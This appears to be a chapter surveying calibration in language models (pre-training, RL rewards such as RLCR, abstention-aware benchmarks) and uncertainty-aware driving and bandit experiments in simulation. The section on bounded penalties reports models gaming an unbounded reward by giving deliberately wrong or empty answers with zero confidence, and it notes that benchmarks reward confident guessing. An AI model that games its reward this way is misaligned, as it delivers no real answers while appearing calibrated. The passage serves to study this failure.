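The whole answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token such as A or B, so the argument Błasiok and colleagues made for classifiers also applies here. Training is unlikely to leave the letters' probabilities miscalibrated when a simple adjustment to them would lower the loss.

Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different sequences of tokens with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure confidence in the meaning. They sample many answers to a question, use a second language model to group those that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

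Next-token training never groups answers by meaning, so it isn't obvious why a model's confidence in an answer's meaning should be calibrated. If that confidence is 70% on questions the model gets right only 60% of the time, the model could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every phrasing of its most likely answer. It would have to start with the first token, so it must already be able to predict how often it will end up giving that answer, though not whether the answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction would reduce its loss. They have only partial proofs that pre-training finds these corrections.

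Their theory predicts calibration for base models that answer in a word or a sentence. It doesn't predict calibration for models after post-training, or for models that reason step by step before answering, since a model can't easily predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and only base models giving short answers were reliably calibrated.

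Even these models are limited, because the log score rewards them for matching the training text, whether or not it is true. If a third of the documents on a subject repeat a popular myth, the best forecast of the text gives the myth a probability of one third.

A calibrated model can still print false statements. If it has no information about someone's birthday, its calibrated forecast gives each date about one chance in 365. A date picked at random from this forecast will nearly always be wrong, and the reader sees the date but not its 0.3% probability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that good text prediction leads to such errors, known as hallucinations, even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly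 once in the training text, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict the text poorly.

### Why rewarding only correct answers undoes it

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward for problems with checkable answers is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has 30%, and that the model gives A with probability q. Its expected reward is

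0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is largest at q = 1. A base model that gave A 70% of the time would be right on 58% of such questions. After training, it would give A every time and be right on 70%. Accuracy improves, but the model's probability for A no longer indicates how likely A is to be right. With two possible answers, this reward is one minus the absolute error, the improper score discussed earlier, under which the best report for a 70% belief is 100%.

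Training on human preferences has a similar effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers and the model is rewarded for the kind they prefer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, point out that this encourages the model to concentrate its probability on the preferred answer instead of matching the frequencies of the possible answers. They found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, produced the worst calibration of the methods compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). Further fine-tuning aimed partly at calibration reversed much of this loss of calibration.

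OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known early example of training that made a model's calibration worse. In the report's charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the probabilities that the pre-trained model gives to answers A to D on multiple-choice questions closely match how often those answers are correct. After reinforcement learning, they match much less well.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

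A developer can estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, by sampling several answers and counting how often they agree, or by asking the model to state a number, such as "80%". Because the stated number is part of the text, the model can give it even when post-training has pushed its token probabilities towards 0 and 1. Rewarding only correct answers does not train the model to make that number accurate either.

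Tian and colleagues compared models' token probabilities with their stated confidence on questions about trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Token probabilities weren't available for many commercial models, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers. For stated confidence, they asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right, or for four guesses with a probability for each. The table gives the ECE.

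| Model and questions | Sampled confidence | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, misconceptions | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence had lower calibration error than sampled confidence in every row. Asking for four guesses helped most on science and misconceptions, much as people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. But lower calibration error did not always mean a better Brier score. After temperature scaling, GPT-4's Brier score on the science questions was almost the same with sampled confidence (0.186) as with four stated guesses (0.185), evidently because sampled confidence was better at separating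 right answers from wrong ones. On the misconceptions, stated confidence improved the score from 0.362 to 0.245. With Claude 1 on trivia, stated confidence with one guess scored 0.160, worse than the 0.117 for sampled confidence.

Calibration can also differ greatly between successive models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were right.

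Some of the damage post-training does to calibration can be repaired without labelled answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts a post-trained model's confidence by comparing the model with a pre-trained one. The method reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 21.2% to 7.0% with the much smaller Gemma-3-12B as the reference. It also reduced ECE from 25.2% to 5.4% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on example answers and then on preferences.

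GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the training experiments below use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The experiments show how changing the reward affects a small model, but they can't replace measurements of the leading models of October 2026. Given the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a developer who relies on a new model's confidence would have to measure it again.

### Adding a proper score to the reward

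If a reward for correct answers destroys calibration, an obvious remedy is to reward calibration too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

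R = y − (q − y)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one given with the same confidence scores −0.81. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a data set whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model could not answer many of the questions reliably. For comparison, they trained the same base model with the ordinary reward for correctness and asked it for its confidence after training. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict when this comparison model was right. The unfamiliar tasks in the table are six other sets of questions, on trivia,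 mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar AUROC | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

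The ordinary model answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly but nearly always stated a confidence close to 100%, hence its ECE of 0.37. Its AUROC was 0.50, meaning its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so relabelling its confidence scores could have done little more than change them all to 63%. The model trained with RLCR was about one percentage point less accurate, but its confidence varied across questions in line with its accuracy.

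In a separate mathematics experiment with 15,000 training problems, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with an accuracy of 72.7% compared with 72.9%. The classifier also reached an ECE of 0.10 and was better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67), but it requires a second model.

Its gains on unfamiliar tasks were large, although an average gap of 21 percentage points is still too wide for a decision with a threshold near 1%. Averages can also make a bad method look good. On one set of common-sense questions, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the ordinary model, which always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, looked well calibrated by coincidence.

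Damani and colleagues also tested the effects of the reward and the written analysis separately. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its doubts reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its output from 249 tokens to 113. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. The same training worked about as well on OLMo-2-7B, reducing the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09, but on the newer Qwen3-8B the ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

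### Why the penalty must be bounded

A model could in principle exploit this reward by choosing answers it is sure are wrong and stating zero confidence, which would give perfect calibration. The algebra for the Brier score shows why that doesn't pay. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

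If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p, which earns an average reward of p². This reward rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25 on average, and one that is certainly wrong earns nothing.

With the log score in place of the Brier score, the expected reward for honest confidence is

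p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, gets 0, so it scores higher than an honest attempt with an even chance of success. It also scores higher than any other answer whose chance of being right is between zero and about 65%. Multiplying the reward for correctness by 5 would shrink this range to below about 2%, but no multiple removes it, because the log score's penalty grows without limit.

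Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, or could give an invalid answer. When trained with the log score, it gave the invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every round, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was perfect. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07, so models don't always learn to exploit this loophole in practice.

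In one experiment, a model trained on the Brier penalty alone, with no reward for correctness, learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

The algebra shows that the answer with the highest reward is also the one most likely to be right, but not that training finds that answer as quickly as with the ordinary reward. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, object that matching confidence to each outcome adds a noisy target that fits poorly with learning to reason. When they varied the weight of the Brier penalty, accuracy and calibration traded off, and no setting consistently improved both.

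Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also retrained models with RLCR and found a drawback. The table shows their mathematics results alongside the original ones. Their tests include harder competition problems, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Study and model | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
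| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Calibration improved in all four rows, but the Llama model lost more than seven percentage points, so the claim that the improvement has no downside is wrong.

The formula p² suggests one possible reason. Under the ordinary reward, raising an answer's chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, the same improvement adds only 0.02, while going from 85% to 95% adds 0.18. RLCR therefore gives a model little incentive to improve on problems it nearly always gets wrong. Halving the weight of the Brier penalty would raise the 0.02 to 0.06. Raising the weight above 1 would break the guarantee, because the model would again gain by replacing its answers to some difficult problems with ones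 sure to be wrong.

Wang and colleagues propose to reward differences in confidence instead. They interrupt the model's reasoning at several points and make it answer immediately, several times, to estimate its probability of success from there. A small network called a probe predicts the same probability from the model's internal state. The model receives an extra reward equal to the probe's average confidence at the points where success is more likely than not, minus the probe's average confidence at the others. If the probe gives 80% and 60% at two promising points and 40% and 30% at two poor ones, the extra reward is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35.

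This extra reward is not a proper score, since it would be largest if the probe gave 100% and 0%. The calibration comes from the probe, which the researchers train separately with the log score. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, the method had an accuracy of 61.8% and an ECE of 0.091, compared with 62.1% and 0.130 for the ordinary reward and 61.0% and 0.189 for RLCR. However, the ECE for RLCR is based on stated confidence and the other two on probes, so part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured confidence. Before any of this training, the model already had an ECE of 0.101 with a probe. On one of the five sets, MATH-500, RLCR was better calibrated than the new method, with an ECE of 0.065 against 0.133.

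RL-ARC keeps RLCR's reward but has the model report a second number, its confidence r that its reasoning was sound. It adds a penalty proportional to (q − r)² when the answer is right and to r² when it is wrong. On unfamiliar tasks, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.16 with RL-ARC, compared with 0.20 with RLCR and 0.50 with the ordinary reward. On mathematics, its accuracy was within half a point of its accuracy with the ordinary reward, but the Llama model still lost almost three points of accuracy.

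The extra penalties make the reward improper. With both strengths set to 1, a model that chooses r to suit itself gets the highest expected reward by stating

q = p / [1 + p(1 − p)]

The best stated confidence for an answer with a 70% chance of being right is then about 58%, and weaker penalties bring it closer to 70%. Lowering confidence improves calibration when a model is still overconfident, as these models were on unfamiliar tasks, but it would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

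### Small models trained directly on scoring rules

Many decisions, such as whether a message is spam or which of twelve departments should receive a letter, need no written reasoning. Several developers now build small models that take a list of options and return a probability for each, without generating text. Because the output is a forecast, developers can train these models directly on a proper scoring rule, as with an image classifier, without reinforcement learning.

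Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, trained language models on the sum of the log score and the Brier score. When a text lacked the evidence to decide, the training target gave every option the same probability. Their model passes its input through the same layers up to eight times. On 10,027 test decisions, most of them from sources outside the training data, it had an accuracy of 72.0% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093. Two models that ran only once, trained on the same loss and data, were each right on about 58% of the decisions, but their ECEs were 0.069 and 0.137. Training on proper scores therefore did not by itself determine how well calibrated a model was, and the model with the lowest ECE was one of the two least accurate.

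The study tested repeated passes rather than scoring rules, so it provides only weak evidence about the value of adding the Brier score. One larger model had an ECE of 0.113 with the combined loss and 0.119 with another developer's training code, which uses only the log score. The two training recipes also differed in other ways.

*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for one organization's routine decisions, such as which unit of a public legal office should handle a court letter. They argue that direct training on a proper score reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning on a similar reward, with less random variation during training. The paper comes from Softplan, which is developing the model, and reports what it calls a minimal validation on public and synthetic data. A first version trained on real legal documents agreed with the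 company's existing language-model classifier on 91% of new ones. That figure doesn't measure accuracy or provide evidence of calibration.

The design addresses a weakness that better training scores may not reveal. Antunes and colleagues cite an independent test of Jev, a commercial model of this type, in which swapping the words "yes" and "no" between two descriptions changed about half of the answers. In their own model, the order of the options can't affect the probabilities, because the network processes each option separately until a final step that ignores order.

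### Tests that reward guessing

Developers choose training methods partly by how well the resulting models do on public tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a model is certain to get 70 of 100 questions right and has a 20% chance on each of the other 30. Answering "I don't know" to those 30 gives a score of 70, while guessing gives, on average, a score of 76 and 24 false answers.

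They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. At 80% the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer. The guessing model above would now score 76 − 72 = 4, and the one that says "I don't know" when unsure would still score 70.

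This is Chow's rule applied to exams, and some national exams have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because otherwise nothing specifies how cautious a model should be. They also want it included in established tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software repairs, because a separate test for hallucinations would have less influence. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which depends on the user and the task.

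Their case rests on incentives, and changing the leaderboards would help only if developers also changed the rewards they train on. Experiments with such rewards give their case qualified support. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to the ordinary reward and finds that its size controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate values considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. But in Damani and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining did not learn to give good probabilities. When asked for its confidence on HotpotQA, it had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary reward and 0.03 for RLCR. They add that a model that abstains on hard questions stops attempting them and so has less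 chance to improve.

The difference arises because a fixed reward for abstaining tests only one threshold, which a model can learn without exact probabilities. Varying the threshold removes this difference. If the points in Kalai and colleagues' test are multiplied by 1 − t, where t is the threshold, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 if its answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong, which is exactly half of the RLCR reward.

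## Simulation experiments on braking and exploration

In the training experiments on language models, the model's stated confidence affected its score but not any later action. A simulator lets researchers make a vehicle act on its uncertainty and count the crashes that follow. They can also restart the same scene with a different rule, which is impossible on a public road.

### From perception to planning

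Driving software usually works in stages. A perception component identifies objects from the sensor data, a prediction component forecasts how they will move, and a planner chooses the steering and speed. McAllister, Gal and colleagues argue in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) that each stage often fails to pass its uncertainty on to the next. In their example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the automated car's path. The perception component detects the car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing.

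Suppose perception gives a 10% probability that the oncoming car is in the turning lane. Cars in that lane turn across the automated car's path 80% of the time, and other cars do so 0.5% of the time. If perception passes on only its most likely answer, the predicted probability of a turn is 0.5%, which is below the braking threshold of 1/101, so the automated car drives on. If perception is just as wrong about the most likely lane but passes on the 10%, the predicted probability becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 8.45%, and the automated car should brake.

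This calculation needs a calibrated probability but no distribution over a network's weights. McAllister and colleagues nevertheless recommend Bayesian networks for every stage, partly because they doubt that uncertainty estimates from ensembles can always be combined meaningfully. Their position paper includes no driving experiment. In 2017 they knew of no work on scene prediction that accepted uncertain inputs, and they warned that passing on many samples of the possible scene could be too slow for real-time use. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Mimir* (2025), for example, combines uncertainty propagation with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates its output by removing noise in steps.

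### Slowing down when the collision forecast is unsure

A robot that learns to avoid collisions from its own experience has to have some. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, tried to keep those collisions slow. They trained several networks to predict, from a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, whether a collision would follow. Each network learned from its own random resample of the data, called a bootstrap sample, and the researchers also used Monte Carlo dropout. The logit f therefore varied between networks and between runs. The vehicle used a deliberately cautious probability:

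p̃ = L(mean of f + λ · standard deviation of f)

Here L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a logit into a probability, and λ sets the degree of caution. The planner multiplied p̃ by a constant and by the square of the speed, then added the result to a penalty for missing the target speed.

For example, suppose the mean of f is −3 and λ is 1. Then p̃ is 5.7% if the standard deviation is 0.2 and 27% if it is 2. Suppose also that the constant is 5, the other penalty equals the shortfall from a target of 1.2 metres per second, and the collision probability doesn't depend on speed. The best speed is then 1.2 metres per second in the first case and 0.37 in the second.

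Kahn and colleagues first tested this on a simulated quadrotor drone, which had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. With λ at zero, the drone came close to the target speed but had fast collisions during training. Raising λ made the collisions slower but also slowed learning.

To test whether the slower collisions came simply from making the drone more cautious everywhere, the researchers replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Values of 0.1, 1 and 10 didn't improve safety and made the drone worse at its task. A value of 100 made it much safer but much slower. Raising the collision penalty without using uncertainty didn't reduce collisions. The uncertainty estimate must therefore have contained information about when caution was needed.

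The researchers repeated the test with physical vehicles. A quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions when it took uncertainty into account, but its final speed fell short of the target. A radio-controlled car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, with similar final performance. The car result comes from only two complete runs per setting, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Warnings before a crash

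Uncertainty could also serve as an alarm. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) tested this in Udacity's driving simulator in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. Their network was an end-to-end controller, meaning it predicted a steering angle directly from camera images. They ran each image through the network 128 times with dropout and used mutual information to measure how much the predictions disagreed.

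A threshold on this measure gave a warning three seconds before 73% of crashes and at 28% of normal moments. Michelmore and colleagues chose the threshold from the same recordings, so it might do worse on new drives. They recorded the warnings but did not let the car act on them.

Whether the car should brake after an alarm depends on how common crashes are. With the earlier losses of 1 for needless braking and 100 for failing to brake, and assuming that braking always prevents the crash, the car should brake only if the probability of a crash exceeds 1/101. If a crash follows one moment in 1,000, there will be about 380 false alarms for every correct one. The probability of a crash after an alarm is then only 0.26%, so the car should ignore the alarm. The alarm improves decisions only if crashes follow between about 0.4% and 2.6% of moments. If crashes are rarer, the car should never brake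 for the alarm, and if they are more common, it should brake even without one.

In a second study, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) let the car act on the warnings. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and placed the car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. They measured confidence as the share of sampled networks whose steering angle was close to the chosen one. If half the networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average angle sends the car straight into it, but a confidence of only about 50% reveals the disagreement.

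The car slowed and alerted the operator when confidence fell below 0.7. Below 0.6, it braked and asked the operator to take over. It also slowed when confidence was high but mutual information exceeded 0.45. In unfamiliar conditions, these rules raised the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.00 to 0.90, with a margin of error of 0.05. In the scene used for training, the car stayed safe in every simulated run and never stopped to ask for help.

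The second result shows that the car did not stop needlessly on a familiar road. But a car that stopped whenever the scene looked unfamiliar would have done well in both tests. Measuring needless braking would also require tests on unfamiliar roads with no obstacles.

The same study compared three Bayesian approximations on a roundabout in different weather, without the braking rules. Variational inference was the safest overall, with a score of 0.91. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, has the best theoretical justification because it approaches the exact Bayesian answer given enough computation. It scored 0.77, because its widely varying predictions more often took the car outside the safe area. Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect safety score in the training conditions, but it failed badly in rain and scored 0.58 overall.

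### Planning with an ensemble

An ensemble can affect which route a car takes around a hazard, as well as whether it stops. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several networks to imitate CARLA's autopilot in one simulated town. Each network gives a possible path a log-likelihood, which is higher for paths the autopilot is more likely to take. The variance of these log-likelihoods across the networks measures how unfamiliar the situation is.

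The planner can combine the networks' scores in different ways. Suppose three networks score one path at −1, −1 and −10, and another at −5 each. The first path has the better average, −4 against −5, so a planner that averages will choose it. A planner that uses each path's worst score will choose the second, because one network assigns the first path an extremely low probability.

Filos and colleagues then tested the planners on roads unlike those in training. The table shows the percentage of trips that reached their destination without a collision or traffic violation.

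| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, best score | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The second row is a control because it also uses an ensemble but relies on the most optimistic network. It did worse than a single network on turns and roundabouts, so the improvement in the last two rows came from how the planner used disagreement and not just from having more networks. The cautious planners still failed on most roundabout trips. On unusual turns, the averaging planner also had 41% more infractions per kilometre than the single network, although both figures varied a lot between trials.

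Filos and colleagues tested whether disagreement within the ensemble could warn of danger. They collected 50 crashes for each method and checked that method's uncertainty four seconds before each one. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning sign, but the single network's likelihood was not. In another experiment, the autopilot supplied demonstrations when the ensemble was uncertain, and the ensemble learned from them. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations.

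### What the driving tests leave out

A simulator gives researchers control over the weather, the road and the starting position, and it records every collision. It also lets them choose the number of runs in advance. Michelmore and colleagues' 2019 study uses a standard bound, under which n independent runs estimate a probability to within θ, except with probability γ, if

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Estimating the probability of a crash to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 runs. Reducing the margin to 0.001 requires about 1.8 million, so a few hundred successful runs provide little evidence about rare crashes. The confidence guarantee applies only to the conditions that the simulator generates.

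Real sensors can become dirty, misaligned or faulty, but Filos and colleagues assumed that the car always knew its exact position, and the 2019 CARLA controller drove from greyscale images of 64 by 48 pixels. Researchers can also simulate only the hazards they think of. For example, they already knew about the roundabouts that were new to the networks. The networks are also small and date from 2017 to 2020, so their failure rates do not describe current driving software.

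These tests also simplify the consequences of each decision. An infraction count gives a minor violation the same weight as a serious crash. Kahn and colleagues weighed lost speed against collisions, but they chose the weights themselves. A real braking decision would also have to account for the risk of being hit from behind and the effect of repeated false alarms on passengers' willingness to use the car.

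### Exploring with a bootstrapped ensemble

Disagreement among networks should make a car slow down, but it can be a reason for the delivery robot to try an unfamiliar route. Bootstrapped exploration uses disagreement in this second way. In the version that Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) tested in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, several networks learn from overlapping records of the same experience. Each new result enters each network's record with a fixed probability, such as 80%. For every decision, the system picks one network at random and takes the action for which that network predicts the highest reward. Picking a network at random replaces the random draw in Thompson sampling.

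Suppose a robot has four networks, A to D, which all correctly estimate that the familiar route is on time 65% of the time. Their estimates for a new route differ because they began with different random weights. As a simplification, suppose each network starts with three invented trips on the new route, of which 0 were on time for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D. Their estimates are then 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Only C and D give the new route a higher estimate than the familiar one, so the robot has a 50% chance of taking it.

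| Trip | Network picked | Route and result | Networks that record it | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | C | New, late | A, C, D | 0% | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | B | Familiar, on time | A, B, D | 0% | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | D | New, late | B, C, D | 0% | 25% | 40% | 60% |

The last four columns show the estimates for the new route. After the first trip, only D still gives it a higher estimate than the familiar route, so the chance of taking it falls to 25%. After the third trip, no network does, and the robot stops trying it. If the new route is actually on time 80% of the time, the chance of two late arrivals in a row is 4%. When that happens, the robot will never correct its mistake as long as the familiar route keeps its 65% rate. Exact Thompson sampling, starting with every success rate equally likely, would still choose the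 new route about 4% of the time. Using more networks or occasionally choosing at random reduces the risk of giving up too early.

### Bandit comparisons

Riquelme and colleagues compared many approximations on contextual bandits. In these problems, a system sees a description of a case, chooses an action and learns the reward for that action only. The researchers measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. The table shows results on five problems built from real data sets, scaled so that choosing at random scores 100. Lower scores are better. All five methods use the settings the researchers guessed in advance.

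| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 66.2 |
| Variational inference | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |
| Bayesian last layer | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |

After trying every action three times, the ordinary network always chose the action with the highest predicted reward. Variational inference still did worse than this network on four of the five problems. Its uncertainty estimates need a lot of training to settle, and a bandit has to act before then. Tuning variational inference on Statlog reduced its regret there from 12.6 to 1.9, but a system facing a new problem usually has no chance to tune first.

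The Bayesian last layer avoids some of this difficulty. An ordinary network learns features, and an exact Bayesian linear regression uses them to predict rewards. The regression can update after every observation, even if the network updates less often. Riquelme and colleagues found this approach robust and easy to tune, although it wasn't always the best in the table.

These comparisons measured regret, not calibration, so they don't directly show that a method with good uncertainty estimates explored badly. A linear experiment gives clearer evidence because its exact posterior is known. The researchers approximated that posterior by keeping the correct variance for each coefficient but ignoring the correlations between coefficients. On Covertype, regret rose from 34.4 with the exact posterior to 95.5, almost as bad as choosing at random. A second approximation also ignored the correlations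 but used smaller variances, and it had the same regret as the exact posterior.

To see why, suppose two coefficients each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, so the data constrain their sum much more tightly than either coefficient. The variance of the sum is 0.2. Ignoring the correlation raises it to 2, so the system keeps acting on combinations that the data have practically ruled out. The second approximation shrinks each variance to 0.19, which gives the sum a variance of 0.38. It understates the uncertainty about each coefficient but is much closer for the sum, which is what affects the decision.

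Exploration also affects which data a system collects. If an approximation makes the system repeatedly choose the same poor action, it will learn that action's reward accurately but not the rewards of the other actions. Its posterior may then closely match the exact posterior for the data it has collected, even though it has already missed most of the available reward. Comparing the two posteriors at that stage would not reveal the failure.

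Riquelme and colleagues built an artificial problem, the wheel bandit, to make exploration harder. Each case is a random point in a circle of radius 1, and the system chooses among five actions. One action is safe and always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0 in the inner part of the circle, but near the edge one of them gives about 50, and which one depends on the quarter of the circle. If the inner part has a radius of 0.95, fewer than 10% of cases offer the large reward. A system that always takes the safe action predicts its reward almost perfectly and averages 1.2, while the best policy averages about 6.0. Bootstrapping, dropout and random noise in the weights all helped on some of the real data sets, but the researchers report that these methods couldn't solve the difficult artificial problems.

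### Joint predictions

The two coins in the first section had the same forecast for one flip but different forecasts for two. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) show that this difference can matter even when a system makes only one decision and has no chance to learn from it. For example, a service might recommend two films to a new viewer, with the goal that the viewer enjoys at least one. Viewers are split evenly between two types, and the new viewer's type is unknown.

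| Film | Type 1 enjoys it | Type 2 enjoys it | Forecast for a new viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 50% | 62% |
| 4 | 50% | 73% | 62% |

Suppose two systems both give the perfectly calibrated single-film forecasts in the last column. The first system treats the films as independent, so it calculates a 75% chance that a viewer will enjoy at least one of films 1 and 2, and an 85% chance for films 3 and 4. It recommends films 3 and 4, which succeed with 87% of viewers. The second system accounts for the fact that anyone who dislikes film 1 will enjoy film 2, so it recommends those two and succeeds almost every time. A robot that sends duplicate parcels by two routes faces the same problem if both routes cross the same bridge, because a closure would delay both parcels.

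Developers can test joint predictions by applying the ordinary log score to several outcomes together. If ten flips all land tails, the log score is 6.9 for a forecaster who believed the coin was fair and 0.7 for one who believed it always lands on the same side, with either side equally likely. A mixture of heads and tails would give the second forecaster an infinite penalty.

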